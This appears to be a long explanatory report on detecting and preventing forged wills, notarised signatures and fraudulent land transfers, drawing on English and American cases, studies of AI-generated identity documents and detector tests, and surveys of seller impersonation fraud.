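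The unlikelihood of forgery is a base rate, so it depends on which group of wills the judge considers. Forgery may be very rare among all wills, but it must be more common among those that surface weeks after a death, leave everything to someone outside the family and have no paper trail. Either approach would probably have given the same result on the facts of *Khatun*. The choice matters more where an objector has good reasons for suspicion but little direct evidence.

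Courts can also reject a doubtful will without deciding whether anyone forged it. Solicitors Journal's *Ugolor v Ugolor* reports a 2026 judgment against a homemade will that left a mother's estate to one of her several children. The court found that she probably did not know or approve its contents, and that the son who stood to benefit had probably drafted it.

### Leigh Voysey and other false witnesses

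In 2021 Leigh Voysey claimed to be the sole beneficiary of the will of Maureen Renny, her former headmistress, whose estate in Hertfordshire was worth about £4 million. Voysey had left the school more than 30 years earlier and, according to the police, had befriended Renny on a single occasion before her death. Renny's family had never heard of Voysey or the will and went to the police (Summerbell, 2024, *Trio jailed for attempting to pocket £4 million fortune*).

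The will was on a form that the High Court judge described as "something taken from the internet or bought from a shop". GB News' *Ex-head girl who forged old headmistress' will in bid to claim £4.2m* adds that it was reportedly in Voysey's handwriting, and that its witnesses were two of her friends, whom Renny did not know. A shop-bought form filled in by a beneficiary can still be a valid will if the testator signs it in front of two witnesses. This one was so improbable because a woman with relatives and an earlier will would have left everything to someone she barely knew, in front of two witnesses she did not know at all.

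BBC News' *Trio jailed for forging £4m will of ex-head teacher* reports that Voysey and her two witnesses pleaded guilty in October 2024. Voysey was sentenced to six and a half years in prison, and the witnesses to three and a half and two and a half. According to Kingsley Napley, the conviction then allowed the beneficiaries of Renny's 2016 will to win in the High Court without a trial. The police said the family had by then spent thousands of pounds on civil proceedings.

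The two-witness rule relies on the difficulty of finding two people who will lie, but in several English cases this was not difficult. Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Rickard Robinson Neale Dunkley and Alsford Sentencing Remarks* (2022) concerns a murderer who had forged wills in the names of the victim and his mother, and persuaded friends or acquaintances to witness both. In another case, a beneficiary's partner allegedly used a private Facebook group for army engineers to find a man who then appeared as a witness. B P Collins' *Forged wills who has the burden of proof* reports that the judge called the witnesses' account "pure fiction".

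These cases show the value of questioning witnesses separately about how they knew the testator, who telephoned them and what else happened that day. Shea notes that an attesting witness counts as a witness of the court and has a duty to describe the signing to any party who asks. Because the fraud failed in all of these cases, they don't show how often false witnesses succeed.

### Wills made after the death

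Many forgers write the will only after they learn they won't inherit. Kingsley Napley's *Contesting a will if fraud, theft or forgery is involved* (2023) describes how Stewart Pearman tried to take more than £2 million that a friend had left to an air ambulance charity. Two witnesses first said they had seen her sign a document in his favour, then admitted they had signed it after she died.

Nelsons' *Unravelling A Forgery* describes a case in which handwriting experts were of limited use because they did not have the original will. The judge relied instead on transcripts of telephone calls. Shortly after the death, the defendants had told the dead man's insurers that there was no will, and had learned that they would therefore inherit nothing. Anyone investigating a will that surfaces late should ask banks, insurers and the funeral director what the family told them in the first few weeks.

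A forged will can carry a genuine signature. In *Patel v Patel* (2017), a son had blank sheets signed by his mother, and he printed a will around one of the signatures. A comparison of handwriting alone would therefore have supported the forgery. Maitland Chambers' *In Re The Estate Of Patel v Patel (2017)* (2017) notes the peculiar layout this required, and that no document from before 2015 mentioned the will, which was supposedly made in 2005. According to Stewarts, experts found that the mother's signature had faded more than the witnesses' and was on the paper before the text.

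### What Gill v Gill adds

Williams (2026), in *Kamaljit Singh Gill v Manjit Singh Gill & Anor*, upheld a will made in 2011, although one son repeatedly said at trial that his father's signature was false. The son had started his claim in 2024, eight years after the grant, arguing that his father had been coerced or had not understood the will. When he later alleged forgery, the court gave him 14 days to apply to add the allegation with full details. He never applied, so Williams declined to consider it.

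The case therefore shows that an objector has to allege forgery formally, with facts to support it. It is not evidence of how courts detect forged signatures, or a finding that this one was genuine. Alleging forgery without good grounds is also risky. In *Packer v Packer* (2025), which Kingsley Napley describes, a widow accused her sister-in-law of fabricating two wills, then withdrew the claim after seeing the files' metadata. The judge held her to the usual rule that a party who changes their case pays the costs of doing so.

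Even an objector with grounds may struggle to pay for a trial. The Independent's *Family win £700k inheritance fight with mum's boyfriend over forged will* describes how a dead woman's partner relied on a forged will and a forged Cypriot marriage certificate. He had to pay the family's costs, which their barrister put at about £206,000, according to Today's Wills and Probate. That is nearly 30% of the money in dispute. If a dispute over £150,000 cost as much, the family might sensibly settle with the forger.

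### Copies and lost originals

When nobody can find an original will that was last in the testator's hands, English and American courts presume that the testator destroyed it to revoke it. Carry Keats revoked her will this way in 2022 by tearing it up in hospital, and Estates Gazette's *Judge rules on family battle over New Forest bungalow and caravan site* reports that her estate therefore went to her sister instead of the friends she had promised it to. A photocopy of the will made a year earlier would still have looked valid.

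The State Bar of Michigan's *In re Hughes Estate* (2026) summarises a recent example of how the presumption works. A probate court had appointed the dead person's sister to administer the estate on the basis that there was no will. A man then produced a copy of a will that named him as administrator. His only evidence was the copy and his own testimony, and he was unclear about where he had found the electronic version. The lawyer he named as its drafter told the court that the document was "not mine". In June 2026, the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the refusal to admit it.

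The court did not find that anyone had forged the copy, and it did not need to, because the presumption requires whoever offers a copy to explain what happened to the original. The presumption is therefore useful against AI-generated documents, although courts developed it long before AI for a different purpose. However, a genuine will lost in a house move may also fail for lack of evidence. A forger can try to avoid the presumption by claiming that a friend or solicitor kept the original and lost it. The court should then ask that person for letters, receipts or a file showing that they had it.

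### Excusing mistakes in the formalities

Michigan courts can accept a document that doesn't meet the formal requirements for a will if there is clear and convincing evidence that the deceased meant it to be one. English courts have no such general power. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended one in 2025. Kingsley Napley explains that the proposal would let a court waive the formal requirements if satisfied that the deceased intended to make a will.

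A court's power to accept wills that don't meet the formal requirements would save the wills of people who sign at home with one witness instead of two. But it could also let in an unsigned draft or a note on a phone, which are much easier to fabricate than an inked page with two witnesses. The main protection is that a judge has to look at the evidence, so a registry could not approve such a document on its appearance alone. A judge should want proof of when the file was made, from a device or account that the beneficiary did not control.

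### Electronic wills

The Law Commission recommended allowing electronic wills to be as valid as paper ones, provided they use a reliable system that links each signature to the person who made it, distinguishes the authentic will from copies, and protects the will from unauthorised changes. Parliament would have to legislate first.

Some American states already allow electronic wills. Utah, Colorado and Washington, among others, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a model law that the Uniform Law Commission published in 2019. The will must be readable as text, and the testator and normally two witnesses must sign it electronically. Each state can choose whether witnesses may attend by video. Unlike the Law Commission's proposal, the model act does not require any particular security system, so a will that meets its rules may be no harder to alter than an ordinary file.

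A well-designed electronic system would be safer than paper against the frauds described above. If an independent service recorded the time of signing, nobody could backdate a will made after the death, and cryptographic signing would reveal later changes. Testators in England can already get part of this benefit by depositing a paper will with the probate service.

Electronic signing gives less protection against a relative who has the testator's phone and passcode. If the relative signed a false will, the system would correctly record that someone had used the testator's account, and the family would face a will that the technical record appeared to support. Kingsley Napley expects fraudsters to find new opportunities if the rules change, but also sees a benefit if a system can prove the testator's identity conclusively.

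None of this technology protects a testator from pressure. A frightened parent can pass an identity check and appear to sign willingly on camera while a son stands out of view. Two independent witnesses in the room have a better chance of noticing, though they may not know the family well enough to understand what they see. In *Gill*, the solicitor who prepared the will said she did not take instructions while family members were present, and Williams accepted this as part of the evidence against coercion. Such a private conversation is a better safeguard than any form of signature, and is equally possible with an electronic will.

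### The plan to destroy paper wills

In December 2023 the UK's Ministry of Justice proposed scanning the wills held by the probate service and destroying most of the paper originals after 25 years. The wills date back to 1858, and the ministry wanted to save on storage costs. It would have kept famous people's original wills. Historians objected that officials cannot predict whose will may matter later, that scanning introduces errors, and that digital archives can fail or be attacked. The consultation closed in February 2024.

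The proposed delay would have protected most families, since few people challenge a will 25 years after a grant. But copying errors are a risk even when everyone is paying attention. In *Khatun*, the parties used a five-page copy of the will throughout the trial. The original had been in the court's files since July 2022, and when Shea had it brought out after the trial, it had six pages. The page missing from the copy contained the attestation clause, so Khatun's lawyer had to abandon the argument that the will lacked one.

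Shea had asked for the original because of *Payne v Payne* (2018), in which the Court of Appeal held that a judge had been wrong to reject a will without seeing the original. The photocopy in that case had visibly cut off parts of the pages. If a registry ever replaces paper with scans, someone should compare every page with the original and record the check before the registry destroys any originals.

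## Notarising a signature

A will needs only two witnesses, and in several English cases forgers found friends willing to lie as witnesses. Notarisation instead uses an official with no stake in the transaction. How much that official does depends on the country, because "notary" refers to two very different offices.

### Two offices with one name

The United States has roughly four million notaries. They are usually ordinary citizens, often bank clerks or legal secretaries, who have a commission from the state. If Margaret Hale's field were in Ohio and she wanted to sell it, she would take the deed to a notary, prove who she is and confirm that the signature is hers. The notary would complete a certificate recording this, stamp it with a seal and hand the deed back. A notary who isn't a lawyer may not advise Hale about the deed and has no duty to check what it says.

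In Germany, France and most other civil-law countries, a notary is a trained lawyer who holds a public office. Germany has fewer than 10,000. A German contract to sell land normally has no effect unless a notary records it. The notary drafts the contract, looks up the property in the land register, checks the parties' identity and capacity, explains what they are agreeing to, and reads the text aloud before they sign. The original stays in the notary's archive, and the parties receive official copies.

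| Forgery | American notary certifying a signature | Civil-law notary recording an act |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger signs Hale's name at home | Prevented if the notary insists on seeing the signer | Prevented, because the parties or their representatives must appear |
| A stranger appears with a forged card in Hale's name | Depends on the identity check | Depends on the identity check, though a longer meeting gives more chances to notice |
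| Someone replaces a page after the signing | Hard to prove, because the notary usually keeps no copy | Exposed by comparison with the original |
| Someone copies the seal onto a deed the notary never saw | Exposed only if someone contacts the notary | Exposed when the notary's office finds no original |
| Hale signs without understanding the deed | Prevented only in obvious cases | Less likely, because the notary must check and explain |

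An impostor with a good forged identity card can deceive both offices. A deceived German notary will still draft the contract correctly and preserve the original, but the wrong person will have signed it. Seller impersonation, in which a fraudster sells property while posing as its owner, exploits this weakness.

The recipient also needs to know what the notary did. German notaries sometimes only certify a signature. They then check the signer's identity but scrutinise the transaction far less, so their seal offers little more protection against swapped pages than an American notary's.

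### Across a desk

An American notary who knows Hale personally can rely on that knowledge to identify her. Otherwise, Hale shows a passport or driving licence, and the notary compares the photograph with her face. Many states also accept a credible witness, who swears to know her. A forged ID or a lying witness could get an impostor past this check.

The forged document can also be a power of attorney, which authorises one person to sign for another. A nephew who presents a forged one can prove his own identity with a genuine driving licence and still have no right to sell his aunt's field. Someone has to ask the aunt, or whoever witnessed her signature, whether she signed it.

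The notary then checks that the signer is acting willingly. For an affidavit, the signer must swear to the contents and sign in front of the notary. For a deed, the signer can usually acknowledge a signature made earlier, so a notarised deed doesn't prove that the notary watched anyone sign it.

Some states require the notary to record each act in a journal, while others make this optional. California requires a journal and, for deeds, the signer's thumbprint in it. The thumbprint remains on record after an impostor leaves with the forged licence.

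Finally, the notary applies the seal. Any scan of a notarised deed shows the seal, so a forger can copy a real notary's name, commission number and expiry date onto a deed the notary never saw. A clerk who checks only that these details are present and valid will accept the forgery. The clerk should find the notary through the state's own list and ask for the journal entry. If there is no journal, the clerk may have to rely on the notary's memory of one document among thirty stamped that week.

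### Over a video call

Remote online notarisation means notarising over a video call, with identity checked electronically. Virginia began allowing it in 2012, and most American states have followed. The rules vary, but a typical session has six steps:

1. Hale uploads the deed to a notarisation service.
2. She photographs her driving licence, and software checks the image for signs of forgery.
3. She answers questions drawn from credit and public records, such as which of four streets she once lived on. A common rule is four correct answers out of five within two minutes. Some services match her details against a database instead.
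4. A notary joins the call, compares her face with the licence and asks whether she is signing willingly.
5. She signs electronically, and the notary adds an electronic seal and a digital signature.
6. The notary or the service keeps a recording of the call and a journal entry, in many states for ten years.

A forged licence can get into this process in two ways. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, calls them presentation and injection. In a presentation attack, someone shows a forged card to the camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds an image into the system without photographing a card. Software that looks for printing dots or the pattern of a photographed screen won't find them in an injected image.

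The knowledge questions keep out strangers who know nothing about Hale, but they are a poor defence against a son who remembers her old addresses or a fraudster with her stolen credit file. They also exclude some honest people, such as recent immigrants with no credit history. A database match shows that a Margaret Hale with that date of birth exists, but not that she is the woman on the call.

A synthetic face could then deceive the notary. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man whom they accuse of 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). He allegedly used forged papers and face-changing software in live video checks. The software failed briefly and showed his own face. The company he targeted was making much the same check as a notary would. It issues digital certificates, which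 people in Spain use to make legally recognised electronic signatures, so a successful attempt could have let him sign in someone else's name. The case is weak evidence of how often such checks fail, because 38 is the number of attempts, not successes.

An electronic seal is as easy to copy as a stamp, since both are pictures. The protection comes from the digital signature, which a forger can't transfer to another file, but the recipient must check it on the file itself. If someone prints the deed for an office that accepts only paper, the digital signature is lost and the clerk sees only a picture of the seal.

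### What image models fail to copy

Manufacturers of identity cards use materials and printing methods that are hard to imitate, such as portraits laser-engraved into polycarbonate and inks that glitter or change colour. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) examined whether image generators reproduce these features. The tests included generating a whole document, placing a clean template in a photograph of a table or hand, replacing the portrait and adding text.

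The generators reproduced the layout and colours but not the fine detail. They smoothed out security patterns, distorted tiny letters and made portraits that looked like grey digital photographs instead of engravings. Changing only the portrait often damaged the background around it. Some models put pictures of bears on Californian licences, apparently because they associate the state with bears.

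AI-generated images of identity cards should worry a notary less when the notary is holding the card. As with generated handwriting, a forger still has to turn the image into a physical object, however good the generator is. The notary can tilt the card to see whether the hologram moves, feel its surface and look at the small print through a magnifier.

Someone who sees only an image of the card gets much less reassurance. The microtext on a genuine licence may look like a grey line in an ordinary phone photograph, so a forger need not reproduce the letters. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression and poor lighting hide the differences between real and generated documents, and a forger can deliberately send a bad photograph. A remote service can refuse low-resolution images and ask for a short video of the card being tilted, two of the safeguards Vinogradov discusses.

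The study is qualitative. It relies on one researcher's expert judgement and gives no error rates. It also didn't test whether the images would pass a working identity check. It used the models largely as supplied, and several were old when it was published. Newer generators probably make fewer mistakes with lettering. An untrained desk notary may also miss a crude plastic forgery, as many did before generative AI.

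### Why laboratory scores don't transfer

Some detectors built for identity cards score very well in published tests. Das and colleagues describe one that made no errors on a public set of printed and on-screen copies. They argue that such results are a poor guide to real use because nearly all public datasets use mock-ups without real security features, as privacy law limits the sharing of genuine identity documents. Only one of the datasets they list contains pieces of real cards, taken from 30 people. A detector trained on mock-ups may learn to recognise the mock-ups instead of signs that a card is genuine.

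Das and colleagues then tested nine detectors and chatbots on unfamiliar cards. They made 140 fake cards with AI editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They also used 136 images of genuine cards. The table shows five of the nine. DINOv2 is a general image model that they had trained further on public datasets, and EdgeDoc is a specialised detector.

| System | Forgeries missed | Genuine cards rejected | Genuine cards rejected if only 1% of forgeries may pass |
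|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.7% | 76.5% | 97.8% |

The first two columns of figures use each system's default threshold. At a threshold strict enough for a house sale, all nine systems rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards. A notarisation service couldn't operate with that rejection rate, so it would have to accept more forgeries or use other checks.

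OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested. The sample was also small, and four photographs of the same card should count as one forgery. The fakes were all physical cards, so the results don't cover injected images, which lack the traces of printing that some detectors rely on.

Commercial systems may do better. In the competitions the survey describes, detectors trained on companies' large private collections clearly outperformed those trained on public data. Outsiders can't check those collections, so a state that approves a notarisation service should ask for results on the licences it issues.

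The survey also describes a study of 20,448 Canadian identity documents from real use. The researchers grouped similar cards and found 276 frauds, of which existing detectors had missed 222, or 80%. The detectors' miss rate for all forgeries is unknown, because nobody knows how many frauds escaped both methods. The study suggests that a service should compare each card with the others it has received, because forgers reuse their designs.

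AI-forged foreign documents currently contain more visible errors than English ones. In 200 attempts to edit text on cards, Das and colleagues got correctly formed characters in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. But a notary who can't read Bengali is unlikely to notice the errors, and later models may not make them.

### OnlyFake and VerifTools

OnlyFake was a website that sold images of forged identity documents for about $15 each. In *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), its creator, Yurii Nazarenko, says he began by editing passport scans by hand, sometimes spending a week on one. He says he then made reusable templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI when it became mainstream.

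Reports often describe OnlyFake as an AI forger, and Das and colleagues say it produced more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives the same number in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, but doesn't mention AI. Vinogradov had already suspected that the site relied mainly on templates and used AI for supporting tasks such as portraits and backgrounds. Nazarenko's account fits that suspicion but doesn't establish how much of the final product came from AI.

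Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026, after his extradition from Romania, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June a Manhattan judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. By November he was living in Asia, Cox reports.

VerifTools, a far larger site, let customers upload a photograph, type in false details and pay for the finished image. Investigators found that it had generated 915,655 documents between May 2023 and August 2025, more than 1,000 a day, according to Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested*. Vinogradov found traces of ordinary image-editing software in samples from the site and concluded that its process was not based on generative models. Cheap forgery on this scale evidently didn't need generative AI, so a notary who looks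 only for signs of AI could miss most of what such a site sells.

The FBI and Dutch police shut the site down in August 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico linked it to about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds but named no operator (*U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*). A day after the shutdown, the operators announced that they had reopened at another address, according to The Hacker News (2025). In April 2026, Dutch police arrested eight men suspected of using the site, not of running it. They also ordered nine other suspects, including girls aged 15 and 16, to report to the police.

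### Checks that don't depend on appearance

Modern passports and many national identity cards contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, which the issuing state has digitally signed. A forger who changes the photograph can't produce a new valid signature. Reading the chip therefore defeats images like those OnlyFake sold, if the service doesn't let applicants skip this check. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen a genuine passport and resembles its owner, and Das and colleagues note that an attacker can relay data from a genuine chip in another location. Most American driving licences have no such chip. The digital identity wallets that EU states are introducing would allow a similar check from a phone.

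A live check against state records shows whether the issuer has a record of the document. Scanning a code printed on the card may not reach those records. In Delhi, police investigating a website bought a forged Aadhaar card, the Indian identity card, and examined its QR code. The code contained only the details they had typed in and had no link to the official database, according to The Pioneer's *2 booked for running inter-State racket involving fake Government ID documents* (2026). A clerk who scanned it would have seen a matching name, but that would not have shown that the card was genuine. Ideally, the state should return its own photograph of the holder, because a check of names and numbers alone will pass a card that combines Hale's real details with someone else's face.

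Recording a session mainly helps after a fraud. Hale could show a court that the woman on the video was somebody else, which would be much harder to prove if nobody had filmed the meeting. But if the impostor used a synthetic face that looks like Hale, the recording could mislead the court, and investigators would also need the payment and connection records. Retention periods can also be too short for property disputes. The dispute over Hale's deed began 35 years after the signing, when a recording kept for ten years would no longer exist.

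Central registers of notarial acts protect against copied seals and swapped pages. Since 2022, German notaries have stored electronic versions of their acts in an archive run by the Federal Chamber of Notaries. Outsiders can't browse it, so anyone who doubts a copy still has to ask the notary's office.

Germany also began allowing people to found limited companies by video that year, but not to sell houses. The chamber provides the video system, and the notary compares the person on screen with the photograph stored on the chip in their identity document. Estonian notaries have handled most acts by video since 2020, including property sales. Signers use a state-issued digital identity and pass a face check, and the notary works in a central system connected to the population and land registers. In both countries, an impostor would have to defeat the state's identity system as well as deceive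 the notary.

### Is a video call weaker than a desk?

Critics of remote notarisation say that the notary can't handle the ID card or see who else is in the room. An impostor can also easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 38 attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success. With in-person notarisation, someone has to turn up and risk arrest for each attempt.

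Supporters of remote notarisation reply that in-person checks can be weaker than critics assume. A notary who meets the signer in person may glance at a licence for a few seconds, have no equipment for testing it and keep no journal. A remote signer has to pass several checks, and the video call is recorded. Remote notarisation also helps people in hospital or abroad, who might otherwise ask a friendly notary to stamp a deed without seeing them.

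Several checks help less if one theft can defeat them all. A stolen credit file may contain Hale's address, her date of birth and the answers to the knowledge questions, and the forger can print the same details on a licence. Comparing the signer's face with the licence adds little if the forger chose the photograph. Against an impostor with this information, a session that relies on card images and questions is probably weaker than meeting a careful notary in person. The session is stronger against a copied seal or a page changed after signing, as long as the recipient checks the digital signature.

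Remote notarisation is probably better than most in-person appointments at establishing identity if it includes reading the chip in the signer's identity document or obtaining the holder's photograph directly from the state. Notaries are still better at detecting pressure on the signer when they meet in person.

Neither Vinogradov nor Das and colleagues tested notaries, so their results don't show how often in-person or remote notarisation fails. A state could measure this by sending authorised testers with forged ID cards to both kinds of notary and counting how many get a seal.

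## Registering a transfer of land

A signed deed goes to the office that keeps the land records. The office's options for dealing with a forgery depend on which of two systems it runs. Most American counties use deed recording, in which they keep a public file of deeds without vouching for them. England, Wales and Australia use title registration, in which the entry in a state register itself establishes who owns the land.

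Suppose Margaret Hale still owns her field but has moved to Spain. An impostor sells it to Daniel Cole, who pays the full price and believes he is dealing with Hale.

### A forged sale under deed recording

A deed to land in Maine goes to a county registry. According to the Maine Legislature's *Commission to Recommend Methods for Preventing Deed Fraud in the State* (2025), registry staff check that a notary has certified the seller's signature, that each signer's name is printed below the signature, and that the page is legible. Staff must record any deed that meets these conditions, even if they suspect a forgery, and they can't remove it afterwards. In many American counties, staff don't check whether the person transferring the land is the recorded owner, according to Fisch and Gogliormella's *Sovereign Citizen Deed Fraud Threatens Property Owners* (2026).

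A forged deed is void in Maine even after it is recorded. It can't transfer the field even to a buyer who acted in good faith, so Hale still owns it. But anyone who searches the records will find a deed from her to Cole, and no careful buyer or lender will deal with her until she clears her title. She may not find out for months or years, perhaps when her tax bills stop arriving or a neighbour mentions the new fence.

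Hale can file a sworn statement that she never signed the deed. The filing gives later buyers notice of a dispute but doesn't settle who owns the field, so she will normally need a court declaration. Maine property lawyers estimated that getting one would take three to six months and cost a few thousand dollars in fees, or $10,000 to $20,000 if Cole fought the case. These are informed guesses, because the lawyers knew of no past Maine case of this kind.

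Inman's *Over half of states have no laws on the books* (2026) quotes a much higher estimate, $50,000 to $150,000 on average, from EquityProtect, which sells protection against title fraud. The two estimates may cover different kinds of dispute, but EquityProtect profits if homeowners expect the higher one.

### The same sale under title registration

If the field is in Kent, HM Land Registry makes the limited checks on the deed and its witness described earlier. It also asks which lawyers acted for each side, and relies on them to have checked their clients' identity. A forged transfer is void in England too, but under the Land Registration Act 2002, Cole becomes the legal owner once the registry registers him as the owner, even though Hale never signed anything.

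Hale can ask the registry or a court to correct the mistake, and will normally get the field back. But if Cole has taken possession, for example by fencing the field and grazing horses on it, he can keep it unless he contributed to the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust to let him keep it. Whoever loses the field can claim compensation, known as an indemnity, from the state. If Hale loses it, the law caps the payment for the land at its value when the registry made the mistake, so she may miss out on years of rising prices.

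English buyers pay before they apply for registration. If the registry spots the forgery before it registers the transfer, Hale keeps the field. But Cole has already paid, and he cannot claim compensation from the state because the registry made no mistake.

Australian law protects the buyer more. A buyer who registers a forged transfer without taking part in the fraud generally keeps the land, and the former owner gets compensation. In 2010 fraudsters sold Roger Mildenhall's investment house in Perth while he was living in South Africa. He found out only when they were about to sell another of his properties.

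| | Maine | England and Wales | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of filing or registering the forged deed | None, but it clouds Hale's title | Makes Cole the legal owner unless someone corrects the register | Makes Cole the owner |
| Who usually ends up with the field | Hale | Hale, unless Cole is in possession | Cole |
| Who compensates the loser | Cole's insurer, if he bought a policy | The state | The state |

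### How an impostor sells someone else's land

A fraudster who impersonates a seller first chooses a property, using public records that show who owns it, where the owner lives and whether it is mortgaged. Fraudsters prefer vacant land because nobody lives there to notice a "For Sale" sign, and a buyer doesn't expect to collect keys or look round a furnished house. Property without a mortgage also suits them because no lender contacts the real owner about the sale or has to be repaid from the price. HM Land Registry (2025) warns that second-home owners and landlords are particularly vulnerable because they don't live in the property.

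The impostor then asks an estate agent to list the land, usually by email. This is the earliest good opportunity to stop the fraud, but Maine law doesn't require agents to take specific steps to identify a seller, and if one agent asks questions, the impostor can try another. The Maine Association of Realtors advises members to send a certified letter to the address on the property's tax bill. An impostor can forge Hale's driving licence but can't easily intercept a letter to her home in Spain. The letter won't reach her if the tax office has an old address, or one that the impostor supplied. Virginia's advisers have proposed publishing the date of every change of address, which would draw attention to one made shortly before a sale.

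When the sale closes, the impostor typically asks to sign by post, in front of a notary of their own choosing. The closing agent should choose the notary instead. *Seller Impersonation Fraud* (2024), a survey by the American Land Title Association (ALTA), the trade body for title insurers, asked companies which notary problems were at least somewhat common in these frauds. Companies most often named fake notary credentials (43%), followed by a real notary's credentials used without consent (31%). Fewer named notaries fooled by forged identity documents (26%) or notaries who took part in the fraud (22%).

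In the two most commonly reported schemes, therefore, no honest notary examined an identity card. The woman who tried to auction Graceland, for example, forged a Florida notary's signature, according to *Protecting Tennesseans from Real Estate Fraud* (2026), a draft report from TACIR, Tennessee's advisory commission on local government. She has since pleaded guilty to mail fraud. A telephone call to the notary might have stopped her, but better tests for forged licences would not have.

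After the closing, the impostor quickly moves the money abroad. The closing agent is often the last person who can prevent the loss, by refusing to release the funds until someone has reached the owner independently.

An attempted sale in Rockland, Maine, shows how late a fraud can come to light. An impostor contacted an estate agent through the property website Zillow and asked for a price below market value. The real owner, who lived in New Hampshire, learned of the attempted sale when a neighbour phoned about the for-sale sign. The title company had also noticed that the seller's signature didn't match the owner's signature from when he or she bought the land.

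Title companies report similar warning signs. According to a handout prepared for the Maine Legislature, 88% of the companies in ALTA's survey named cash sales, 86% a request to sign by post with the seller's own notary, 84% a property with no mortgage, and 83% a seller who refused to meet or take calls. Nobody measured how often honest sales have the same features, and many real owners of vacant land live in another state, have no mortgage and prefer to sign by post. When these signs appear, contacting the owner at an independently known address therefore makes more sense than refusing the sale.

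### How often it happens

England has the clearest official figures. *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (HM Land Registry, 2025) reports that the registry received 4,429,092 applications to create or change entries in the financial year 2024–25 and identified 86 as fraudulent, or about one in 51,500. If the registry ran a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine applications, it would have to investigate about 221,000 genuine applications to find the 86 fraudulent ones.

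The fraud rate for an absent owner's field must be higher than one in 51,500, because the total includes many routine applications that an impostor would have no reason to make. The figure also excludes frauds that nobody has noticed yet.

In the same year, the registry prevented fraudulent applications against property worth more than £59 million and made four indemnity payments for fraud and forgery, totalling £398,964. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of fraud, by value, that the registry stops, because the £59 million is the value of whole properties, while an indemnity covers only somebody's loss, often from a fraud years earlier. The payments also exclude buyers who lost their money before registration.

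No American state in these studies has comparable figures. Virginia's legislature asked for an evaluation of how common deed fraud is. The resulting *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025) drew on a 25-member advisory group, seven interviews and a review of earlier work. The group included notaries, bankers, title insurers and court clerks, so it was well placed to explain where sales go wrong. But the study did not count cases in Virginia, and took its prevalence figures from ALTA, the FBI and the National Association of Realtors (NAR).

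Maine's commission found that nobody collects local figures. Estate agents had told their association about roughly 25 targeted properties in 2024 and at least 22 in the first nine months of 2025. These counts cover only attempts that members chose to report, and the higher monthly rate in 2025 could come from greater awareness.

The widely quoted national surveys have serious weaknesses. In ALTA's May 2024 survey, which received 783 responses, 28% of title companies reported at least one attempt at seller impersonation in the previous year. This figure doesn't measure the share of sales targeted. If each company handled 500 closings a year and the attempts were spread at random, 28% would correspond to about one attempt in every 1,500 closings. Most attempts also don't lead to an insurance claim. ALTA reports that 16% of the companies with attempts in 2023 paid claims, which is about 4.5%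 of all respondents.

ALTA repeated the survey in spring 2026. This time 59% of firms reported at least one case, but only 245 people took part (*Seller Impersonation Fraud Study*, 2026). ALTA had invited all title professionals to answer anonymously, telling them that the fraud "is here, it is growing" (ALTA, 2026). CertifID, a company that sells fraud protection, sponsored the survey.

Firms that have experienced an attempt are more likely to answer such an invitation. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms had experienced one, and 60% of those firms replied but only 20% of the others did. The survey would get 120 replies from affected firms and 160 from the rest, giving a rate of 43% when the true rate was 20%. A real increase since 2024 is plausible, but a change in who answered could account for much of the difference.

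NAR's *2025 Deed & Title Fraud Survey* (Christopherson, 2025) found that 63% of respondents knew of a case in their area in the past year. The respondents were staff of estate agents' associations, not working agents, and several could have been thinking of the same case. Only 22% of those invited replied, and the stated margin of error of 9.7 percentage points implies about 100 answers. The often-repeated finding that the Northeast is worst affected, at 92%, is therefore based on answers from about 15 people. The survey is more useful for showing which kinds of property fraudsters target. In it, 62% of respondents said the latest case they knew of involved vacant land, and 12% said it involved an owner-occupied property.

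### Is AI driving it?

AI could plausibly help an impostor by producing an image of a driving licence, writing fluent emails to an estate agent, and searching public records for suitable land. Maine's commission heard that fraudsters often use AI for such searches, and Jones and colleagues list deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents among the weaknesses in Virginia's system. Neither gives a count of cases, and the Virginia study's appendix on prevalence contains no figure for AI.

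The most confident claims come from companies with something to sell and from officials. ALTA's *Study Finds One in Four Buyers Targeted by Wire Fraud* (2026) cites CertifID research that describes growing threats from "AI-enabled scams". In an earlier CertifID survey, 54% of property professionals had encountered attempted seller impersonation within six months, almost double the rate that ALTA later found for a full year (National Mortgage News, *ALTA adds seller impersonation coverage to its title policy*). Officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, have also warned of a sharp rise in deed fraud fuelled by AI (Cohen, 2026, *Human Diligence Crucial As AI Raises Real Estate Fraud Risks*).

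Police figures from Tennessee don't show a surge in reports of stolen homes after image generators became widely available in 2022. TACIR's data show that owners reported 24 stolen homes in 2019, 27 in 2020, 33 in 2021, 37 in 2022, 31 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. The 2023 total was about one for every 3,000 home sales. Complaints to the FBI about real estate fraud of all kinds fell from 11,727 in 2022 to 9,359 in 2024.

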